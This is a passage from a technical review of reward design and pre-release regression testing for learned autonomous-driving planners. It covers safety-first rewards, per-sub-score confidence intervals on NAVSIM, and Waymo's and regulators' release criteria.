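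$$v_j(x) = v_j(y)\ \text{ for all } j<k \quad\text{and}\quad v_k(x) < v_k(y)$$

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to automated driving. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order, and each rule has a measure of how badly a drive violates it. The order may leave some rules unranked against each other, so engineers do not have to invent a priority where they have no view.

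Suppose the rules are, in strict order of priority: avoid collisions, stay on the road, and make progress. One plan passes a fallen branch with a wheel ten centimetres over the kerb, and another waits behind the branch indefinitely. Neither plan causes a collision, but only the second keeps the car on the road, so the car waits, however much progress it loses.

A plan can therefore do much worse on lower-ranked rules in return for a tiny gain on a higher one. This is worst when the top rule uses a continuous measure, such as the estimated probability of a collision. Two plans almost never have exactly the same probability, so the lower rules hardly ever matter. Designers can avoid this by treating all plans with a collision probability below some threshold as equally safe, which turns the top rule into a constraint on each plan.

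### Progress only after safety

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RefineDrive*, put such a threshold inside a single number. They fine-tuned a vision-language model with four billion parameters using the reward

$$R = 2F + (1 - 0.5F)\,S + 0.25\,F\,P$$

$F$ is 1 if the drive passes NC, DAC and TTC in full, and 0 otherwise. $P$ is ego progress. $S$ is a graded safety score from 0 to 1:

$$S = \sum_k w_k\bigl[(1-\rho_k)\,\bar m_k + \rho_k\,\bar t_k\bigr]$$

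The sum covers clearance from obstacles, time to collision and distance from the road's edge. For each, $\bar m_k$ is the smallest margin during the drive and $\bar t_k$ is the time of the first violation, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights $w_k$ add up to 1, and $\rho_k$ sets how much the timing counts.

A drive that fails any of the three tests scores at most 1, while a drive that passes them all scores between 2 and 2.75, so an unsafe drive can't outscore a safe one by making more progress. The graded score also separates bad drives from each other. For example, a crash after three seconds can score higher than one after one second. This lets GRPO learn from a scene in which every sample crashes, which it can't do with PDMS.

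Before reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues added a correction step. They ran the imitation-trained policy on the training scenes and collected its collisions and road departures. For each failure, the simulator supplied a short diagnosis, such as which object the car hit and when. A search through recorded human trajectories then found a similar path that would have been safe in that scene. The model learned to produce both the diagnosis and the corrected path. In tests, it plans directly and is not given a failed path.

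| Training | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | C | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 98.6 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 81.1 | 100 | 87.7 |
| Imitation, safety-first reward | 97.8 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 88.8 | 100 | 91.2 |
| Imitation, correction | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 100 | 88.6 |
| Imitation, correction, PDMS reward | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 100 | 91.1 |
| Imitation, correction, safety-first reward | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 100 | 91.7 |

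The last three rows are among the best evidence for treating safety separately, because training with either reward started from the same corrected policy and reached the same progress. Training on PDMS raised at-fault collisions from 1.3% to 1.8% of scenes and near misses from 4.1% to 5.1%. The safety-first reward left both unchanged and reduced road departures further. However, that reward both puts safety first and grades it, so the comparison does not show which change mattered more.

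In the second row, the safety-first reward without the correction step raised at-fault collisions from 1.4% to 2.2% and near misses from 4.6% to 5.9%, while PDMS rose by 3.5 points. The policy became less safe on average even though the reward ranked every safe drive above every unsafe one.

The ranking applies only to trajectories sampled in the same scene. When every sample in a group is safe, margin and progress determine the update. The bolder driving learned there may carry over to harder scenes, especially if training divides by the group's standard deviation. This is an inference, but it fits the results of Tang and colleagues and of Rawal and colleagues.

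The choice of correction matters too. Sun and colleagues got almost the same final PDMS when the target was the human driver's actual path (91.6) as when it was the safe path closest to the failed one (91.7). But the policy trained on the human path had 46% more at-fault collisions, with an NC of 98.1 and an EP of 89.0. The results of Run-then-Walk training, which drops progress from the reward in its second stage, also depended heavily on the order of the steps.

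The safety-first reward has no term for comfort, lane keeping or driving in the oncoming lane, so all of these could get worse. Comfort stayed at 100, but almost every planner passes the comfort test. In version 2, the final policy scored 98.1 on driving direction, 94.4 on lane keeping and 82.7 on extended comfort. The planner DriveFine, which Sun and colleagues list under the same corrected evaluator, scored higher on all three (99.5, 97.7 and 83.8) and slightly higher on EPDMS (89.7 against 89.4). We can't tell whether the reward caused these gaps without version 2 scores from before the reinforcement learning.

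Ma and colleagues used a milder form of the same idea in CARE-Drive. They kept PDMS and added a bonus for progress that only faultless drives receive:

$$R_{\text{bonus}} = \text{PDMS} + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[\text{NC}=\text{DAC}=\text{TTC}=\text{C}=1]\;\text{EP}\,(2-\text{EP})$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the drive passes all four tests and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda$ = 1, a near miss at full progress still scores 0.583. A faultless drive with an EP of 0.2 scores 0.667 from PDMS plus a bonus of 0.36, for a total of 1.03. The bonus flattens out as progress rises, from 0.96 at an EP of 0.8 to 0.99 at 0.9, so it adds little reward for the last few metres.

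A car that brakes harder than the comfort limit to avoid a crash loses the whole bonus, because comfort is one of the bonus's conditions. A faultless drive that covers 11% of the reference distance scores about as much as a rough drive that covers all of it. Under PDMS, the faultless drive would have to cover 60% to do the same.

Ma and colleagues found a gain of about 0.1 points of PDMS, which vanished when they doubled $\lambda$. The gain may be due to chance, because their confidence intervals for similar comparisons are about 0.4 points wide. They report only the total score for each value of $\lambda$, so it is unclear whether the bonus shifted the balance between safety and progress. The planner had already trained on PDMS when the bonus stage began, so many of its samples were probably faultless and the condition did little to distinguish between them.

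### Separate value estimates under one reward

DriveRL leaves the scalar reward alone and divides up the prediction of future rewards instead. At each fifth of a second, its reward is

$$r_t = h_t + (1-d_t)\left(g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k} q_{t,k}\right)$$

The penalty $h_t$ for serious events is −1 for a collision and starts at −2 for leaving the road. Such an event also ends the drive and sets $d_t$ to 1. The term $g_t$ is a single bonus of 0.5 for reaching a goal point. The six graded scores $q_{t,k}$ cover crossing lanes, following the centreline, keeping away from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. Xiaomi EV multiplies them so that doing well on one cannot make up for a serious failure on another.

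This reward can still favor taking a risk over waiting. Over a training drive of 110 steps, or 22 seconds, a car that waits without fault can earn up to 1. A faultless drive to the goal earns 1.5, and a crash halfway through the 22 seconds, before the car reaches the goal, earns −0.5. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones and nothing after the 22 seconds counts, setting off with a 25% chance of such a crash is worth the same as waiting. Under PDMS, the break-even chance was 42%.

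DriveRL trains with PPO, but its value function, or critic, makes eight predictions instead of one: one for serious events, one for the goal and one for each graded score. The product of the graded scores is a single reward, so Xiaomi EV divides it between the six in proportion to how far each falls short of 1. The training then computes an advantage for each of the eight parts and adds them up:

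$$A_t = \sum_{c=1}^{8} A_{t,c}$$

The parts add up to the original reward, so their advantages sum to the advantage that a single critic with the same total prediction would give. The policy's objective, including its trade-offs between the parts, is therefore unchanged. Any benefit must come from more accurate predictions or from engineers seeing which part of the expected reward is changing.

The second use needs care because a higher value for time to collision can mean that the car is keeping too little distance. Suppose time to collision scores 0.5, comfort 0.9 and the other four 1, so the product is 0.45. The reward is split in proportion to how far each score falls short of 1. Time to collision falls short by 0.5 and comfort by 0.1, so time to collision gets five sixths of the reward, or 0.375 before the division by 110. If all six scores were perfect, it would get only a sixth, or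 0.167.

On navtest, using exact positions instead of camera images, DriveRL has an NC of 99.8, a DAC of 99.9, a TTC of 99.1, a comfort score of 99.0, an EP of 91.5 and a PDMS of 95.8, compared with a PDMS of 94.8 for human drivers. On navhard, DriveRL's extended comfort score is only 18.2 on the real views and 10.9 on the synthetic ones. Its reward includes a comfort score but no term for extended comfort.

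Red lights show the same weakness more clearly. In a smaller training setup, Xiaomi EV compared a policy that could see traffic lights with one that was also rewarded for obeying them. The extra reward cut red-light violations from 3.88% to 2.03% in scenes where the human driver had complied. Yet the nuPlan score fell in all six tests, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, because it does not include red lights. A team choosing by total score would have picked the policy that ran almost twice as many red lights. The reward behind DriveRL's main results has no traffic-light term either.

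### Does putting safety first stop the car?

A policy that puts safety strictly first might learn to stay parked, because a parked car passes most safety tests. Planners trained without a progress reward slowed down considerably but did not stop. The safety-only version of ZTRS had an EP of 63.3, and Plan-R1 without its progress term scored 68.95 on progress. Some of this movement comes from the test, because many scenes start with the car already moving. ZTRS also uses predicted sub-scores to pick its final trajectory, which may have kept it moving.

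Progress can also rise under a safety-first reward. In RefineDrive, EP rose from 82.0 to 87.2, the same increase as with PDMS. The reward's top priority is a safety threshold that many trajectories can meet, so in most scenes the policy can improve its reward by driving further. A car would be more likely to freeze if every reduction in risk, however small, came before progress.

Even so, the reward in RefineDrive can favour stopping. For drives that pass the three tests, it includes half of the graded safety score but only a quarter of the progress score. A stationary car with a perfect safety score therefore gets 2.5, slightly more than the 2.45 for a car that makes full progress with a safety score of 0.4.

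The reward can also favour taking a risk of crashing, because it ranks outcomes and not risks. Suppose a stationary car would get 2.5, a successful drive 2.7 and a crash 0.3. Setting off has the higher expected reward if the chance of a crash is below about 8%. This threshold is much lower than the 42% for PDMS, but it still allows far more risk than any passenger would accept for four seconds of progress. The designers could lower it further by widening the gap in reward between safe and unsafe drives, but they would again have to choose a number.

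A planner that makes less progress over four seconds can still complete more of a whole route. On navhard's real views, ZTRS had an EP of 66.7, compared with 72.8 for GTRS-Dense, a similar planner that adds human demonstrations to its training. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with rendered camera images, ZTRS completed about 42% of each route on average, while GTRS-Dense completed 34.5%.

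## How can a regression be caught before a new policy is released?

After fine-tuning a policy, a team has to decide whether to release it in place of the old one. The total score can't settle this, because it can rise while collisions increase. A safer procedure tests both policies on the same scenes and judges each sub-score separately:

1. Before the test, the team sets the largest loss it would tolerate on each sub-score. This is the tolerance margin.
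2. It runs both policies on the same scenes with the same evaluator.
3. For each sub-score, it reports both averages, the number of scenes that newly fail and the number that newly pass.
4. It computes a confidence interval for each loss, which is a range of values that fit the results, and accepts the new policy only if every interval excludes a loss larger than the margin.

The last step requires the team to show that the new policy is not worse than the old one by more than the margin. If the test is too small to show this, the policy is not released. If the team instead released any policy that showed no statistically significant decline, a small test would make release more likely, because small tests rarely find anything significant. Medical researchers use the same logic in non-inferiority tests, which check that a new drug is not meaningfully worse than an existing one.

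### A drop in NC from 98.9 to 98.6

Changing the training recipe of AutoDrive-P³ lowered its score for avoiding at-fault collisions (NC) from 98.9 to 98.6. The navtest set has 12,146 scenes, according to *SimWAM*. If every collision counts as a full failure, the earlier planner collides in about 134 scenes and the new one in about 170, or 36 more. Collisions with traffic cones count as half a failure, so the actual counts may be higher.

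With a margin of 0.1 points, or about 12 scenes, the new planner fails because the observed loss is three times that. The interval matters if the margin is looser or if the team wants to know whether the collision rate rose at all.

The published averages don't show which scenes failed, so the simplest calculation treats the two results as if they came from separate sets of scenes. With $p$ as the share of scenes with a collision and $n$ as the number of scenes, the standard error of the difference is

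$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}})+p_{\text{new}}(1-p_{\text{new}})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.011\times 0.989+0.014\times 0.986}{12146}} \approx 0.0014$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it puts the loss between 0.02 and 0.58 points, which barely excludes zero. The published scores are also rounded. If the unrounded loss was 0.2 points, the interval would run from −0.08 to 0.48, which includes zero.

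Both planners actually drove the same scenes, so a paired calculation is possible for anyone with the scene-level results. Scenes in which both collide, or neither does, contribute nothing to the difference. If $b$ scenes newly fail and $c$ newly pass, then

$$\text{loss} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The table shows four possibilities, all of which fit the published scores.

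| Both planners collide | Newly fail | Newly pass | 95% interval for the loss in NC points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134 scenes | 36 | 0 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| 100 scenes | 70 | 34 | 0.13 to 0.46 |
| 67 scenes | 103 | 67 | 0.09 to 0.51 |
| None | 170 | 134 | 0.02 to 0.58 |

With a margin of 0.5 points, the new planner would pass in the first two rows and fail in the last two, so the averages alone can't determine whether it passes. That margin would be very loose, since it allows 45% more collisions. Engineers also can't tell from the averages what to fix. In the first row, the new planner has the same collisions as the old one plus 36 others, which may share a cause. In the last row, it avoids every old collision but has 170 new ones.

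A tight margin requires a large test even when the new policy is no worse than the old one. Suppose the two policies collide equally often, but 34 scenes newly fail and 34 newly pass. The interval for the difference in collision rate then extends 0.13 points either side of zero, so the new policy fails a margin of 0.1 points. At the same rate of changed outcomes, the team would need about 21,500 scenes to bring the interval within the margin.

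All these intervals assume that the scenes are independent, which they are not. *NAVSIM* draws its scenes from recordings at two frames per second, and each scene lasts four seconds, so neighbouring scenes can overlap and a single hazard can cause several failures. *Language2Drive* (2026), which built 38 driving tasks from 19 NAVSIM recordings, groups its results by recording. If the changed outcomes came in groups of three, the intervals in the table would be about 1.7 times as wide, and the third interval would run from −0.07 to 0.66.

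A team can allow for this with a bootstrap. The team draws whole recordings at random, with replacement, until it has as many as in the original test, and then computes the loss. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

### Variation between training runs

NAVSIM gives a policy the same score every time if the policy always makes the same plan for the same scene. Training is less repeatable because the random seed affects the network's starting values and the order of the data. *NAVSIM* reports three training runs of the planner TransFuser that differ only in the seed.

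| Training run | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0 | 91.3 | 94.2 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| 2 | 97.7 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| 3 | 97.9 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 79.3 | 84.4 |

The first two runs differ by 0.3 points of NC, as much as the two recipes for AutoDrive-P³ do. The standard deviation of NC across the three runs is about 0.15, so the standard deviation of the difference between two runs is about 0.22. Adding this to the uncertainty in the third row of the previous table widens the interval to between −0.18 and 0.77. This interval is only a rough guide, because it relies on just three runs of TransFuser, a different planner that learned by imitation.

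This variation matters more for comparing training recipes than for deciding whether to release a particular network. A team releasing a network needs to know whether it is worse than the old one, and the interval over scenes is enough to judge that. A researcher who claims that one recipe is safer than another needs several training runs of each. Ye, Sun and colleagues report one score per recipe, so the drop in NC is weak evidence that their recipe generally leads to more collisions.

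Sub-scores can vary even when the total is stable, because their changes can offset each other. In *Vault*, Xing, Ke and colleagues (2026) trained a planner with five seeds and got PDMS values between 94.52 and 94.60, but the sub-scores could have varied more than this. Among the TransFuser runs, the one with the lowest PDMS has the best NC and TTC, so a team that kept the run with the highest total would have discarded the one with the fewest collisions and near misses.

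### Testing nine sub-scores at once

EPDMS has nine sub-scores, and the more of them a team checks, the more likely at least one is to appear to decline by chance. If nothing has changed, each 95% interval has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a decline. For nine independent sub-scores, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.975^9$, or about 20%.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Nine sub-scores require 99.4% intervals, which are 1.4 times as wide as 95% intervals. The interval in the third row of the paired table would then run from just below zero to 0.59. The 36 extra collisions would therefore count as a decline if the team tested only NC, but not if it tested all nine sub-scores.

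The margin rule does not need this correction, because the new policy must pass every test. If its true loss on NC is larger than the margin, it has at most a 2.5% chance of passing the NC test, and the other eight tests can only reduce its chance of release.

Failures on different sub-scores tend to occur in the same scenes, so the sub-scores are not independent. Seven of the nine fell when the recipe for AutoDrive-P³ changed, but this is weaker evidence of a decline than seven independent drops would be.

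### Who is hit, and how hard?

A collision rate can stay the same while the collisions become more serious. In this invented example, both policies collide in 134 of the 12,146 scenes and have an NC of 98.9.

| Collision | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| With a vehicle, below 10 km/h | 90 | 70 |
| With a vehicle, at 10 km/h or more | 24 | 24 |
| With a pedestrian or cyclist | 20 | 40 |

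The new policy hits twice as many pedestrians and cyclists. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because even if the two policies hit none of the same people, the 95% interval for the increase is 5 to 35 scenes. NC scores each of these collisions as 0, so neither NC nor the total score would reveal the change. The simulator has the type of each road user and the speed of the car, so a team can break down the collisions itself. It should choose the groups beforehand, since dividing the results in enough ways will eventually produce a group that got worse by chance.

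Rare types of scene often have too few examples. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) lists how many of the 1,118 nuPlan scenarios in Val14 belong to each of 14 types. Most types have between 70 and 100 scenarios, but only 53 scenarios involve waiting for a pedestrian to cross, and only 14 involve driving behind a long vehicle. If a policy has no collisions in the 53 pedestrian scenarios, its true collision rate there could still be as high as 5.5%, with 95% confidence. For the 14 long-vehicle scenarios, it could be as high as 19%. A team that cares about pedestrians therefore has to collect pedestrian scenes specifically, because a larger random sample would add very few.

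The average score also depends on the mix of scenes in the test. NAVSIM leaves out most easy driving, so a type of scene can be common in the test and rare on the road. Developers can reweight the results by how often a car meets each type of scene, but only if they have separate results for each type.

### What Waymo checks before a release

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in the United States, reviews each new version of its system against twelve criteria. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company does this before releasing safety-relevant software updates, expanding into new areas or introducing new vehicles. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the criteria in more detail. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, but the paper does not list them.

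Several of the criteria cover the same dimensions as the NAVSIM scores:

- **Predicted collisions.** Waymo estimates collisions per million miles at each level of severity, and compares them with a human benchmark and with earlier releases.
- **Collision avoidance.** Waymo tests conflicts that other road users start, and compares the outcome with that of a reference model of a driver. It grades scenarios in groups, and the minimum passing score varies between groups.
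- **Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.** A separate review brings together notable events involving them from all the other criteria.
- **Impeded progress.** Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars have their own target rates, so a release cannot earn a better safety rating merely by holding up traffic.

None of the twelve criteria is about ride comfort.

In the collision avoidance tests, a better outcome in one scenario can offset a worse one in the same group. Waymo sets separate targets across criteria, but missing one doesn't automatically block a release. People combine the results qualitatively. Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator seldom shows unreasonable risk, but that single events have blocked whole deployments in the past. A committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can also approve a release with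 limits, such as a gradual rollout, a cap on total mileage or fewer miles in certain cities.

Waymo's process therefore catches many regressions that a single score would hide, but it still allows a gain on one criterion to offset a loss on another. Without knowing the targets, outsiders can't check how large these trade-offs are.

### What standards and regulations require

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is a standard for building and evaluating a safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is safe. It covers metrics, including safety performance indicators, but developers set the limits. When the standard was still a proposal, UL said that it defined no pass/fail criteria or acceptable levels of risk. A developer could therefore follow it with separate thresholds or a combined score, as long as the safety case justifies the choice.

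Whether a gain can offset a loss depends on how a rule measures risk. One approach adds everything up. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a method that multiplies the exposure to each kind of scenario by the probability of a crash and the severity of its consequences, and then sums over all the scenarios in which the system may operate:

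$$\text{risk} = \sum_{s} \text{exposure}_s \times P(\text{crash}\mid s) \times \text{severity}_s$$

Such a sum counts a serious injury more than a scrape, unlike NC, but fewer crashes on motorways can still offset more crashes at pedestrian crossings.

Other rules set a limit for each level of harm. Positive risk balance is the principle that an automated vehicle should cause less harm than human drivers. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) applies it separately to each injury level $x$:

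$$k_s\,\lambda_{x,\text{system}} < \lambda_{x,\text{human}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rate of injuries at that level, and $k_s$ is a factor that presumably leaves a margin for uncertainty. Under this rule, fewer minor injuries can't make up for a higher rate of severe injuries than human drivers have. However, a new version can pass even if it is worse than the previous one, as long as it beats human drivers at every level.

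*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes GAMAB, a principle known by its French initials, as a requirement that a new system exceed the safety and performance of existing or previous ones. The name means "globally at least as good", which suggests a comparison of overall levels, so the principle would not necessarily prevent a regression in one type of scene.

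Regulations are less specific. In early 2025, *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* examined United Nations Regulation 157 and the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426. Both required the absence of unreasonable risk and used human driving as the baseline. The EU rules gave net accident statistics as an example of how to set the risk limit, which would allow fewer accidents of one type to offset more of another. The review found it unclear how developers should address aspects of safety that such statistics don't cover. Newer rules may be more precise.

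### Do many thresholds block useful updates?

Suppose an update is harmless and has a 90% chance of passing each of nine independent tests. It passes all nine only 39% of the time. With breakdowns by scene type and severity, a team could easily have fifty tests, and almost no harmless update would pass them all.

A rule that forbids any loss would also block clear improvements. The new recipe for ReCogDrive cut at-fault collisions by about a quarter but lowered progress by 0.6 points. It would probably have passed with a one-point margin for progress, so the problem is more that margins are too tight for the size of the test than that there are too many thresholds.

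Teams can reduce false rejections by pairing the results, testing on more scenes and reserving strict limits for the most serious outcomes. A loss on comfort or lane keeping could prompt a closer look instead of blocking the release, which brings back human judgement, as at Waymo. Setting margins also takes judgement, since accepting a loss of one point of progress but only 0.1 points of NC implies a view of how much each matters. However, the team has to state that view before it sees the results.

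Margins also permit slow decline. If the margin is 0.1 points of NC and five successive releases each lose that much, every release passes, but NC falls from 98.9 to 98.4 and collisions rise by 45%. The team should therefore also compare each candidate with a fixed reference, such as the safest version it has released.

### Sub-scores can become targets too

If engineers know that a release depends on nine sub-scores, they may train for those nine and neglect everything else. Xing and colleagues show how closely training can follow a benchmark. The official NAVSIM evaluator scores the trajectories that their planner, Vault, generates during training. Those with a perfect score go into a pool, and Vault learns to produce similar ones. A second network learns to predict the official total and sub-scores, and chooses the plan with the highest predicted total.

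The pool raised Vault's PDMS from 93.9 to 94.6 and improved NC, TTC and progress. But comfort fell from 99.9 to 99.0, which means the number of failed scenes rose from about 12 to about 121. Reporting every sub-score would reveal that drop, but not a loss that no sub-score measures. For example, a trajectory can enter the pool with a perfect score even if it barely stays within the TTC limit.

One safeguard is to test the new policy on measures that training did not use, such as the smallest distance to a pedestrian, the speed at impact or results in a different simulator. Xing and colleagues trained separate planners for the two versions of NAVSIM, each with its own evaluator, so their version 2 result does not show how a planner trained on version 1 would do on the terms that version 2 adds. Testing that would be a harder check of whether the planner had learned to drive well.

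Knox and colleagues argue for rewarding results rather than ways of driving, and their argument also applies to release tests. A test based on collisions, injuries and completed trips is harder to game than one based on staying near the centre of a lane, but it needs more driving because those outcomes are rarer.

If a team tests fifty versions of a policy on the same scenes and keeps the best, part of that version's lead is luck with those scenes. For its 2024 competition, *NAVSIM* used private recordings, gave entrants only the sensor data and scored their trajectories on its own server. A company can also keep a set of scenes hidden from its engineers and test only release candidates on them.

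Waymo's engineers track metrics from release to release to see whether the software is improving, but at the release review these only supplement the twelve criteria. Favarò and colleagues stress that the metrics are not meant as a cost function to optimise. After approving a release, Waymo introduces it gradually and checks whether its driving on the road matches the predictions. The company can suspend part or all of the service if it finds a new risk.
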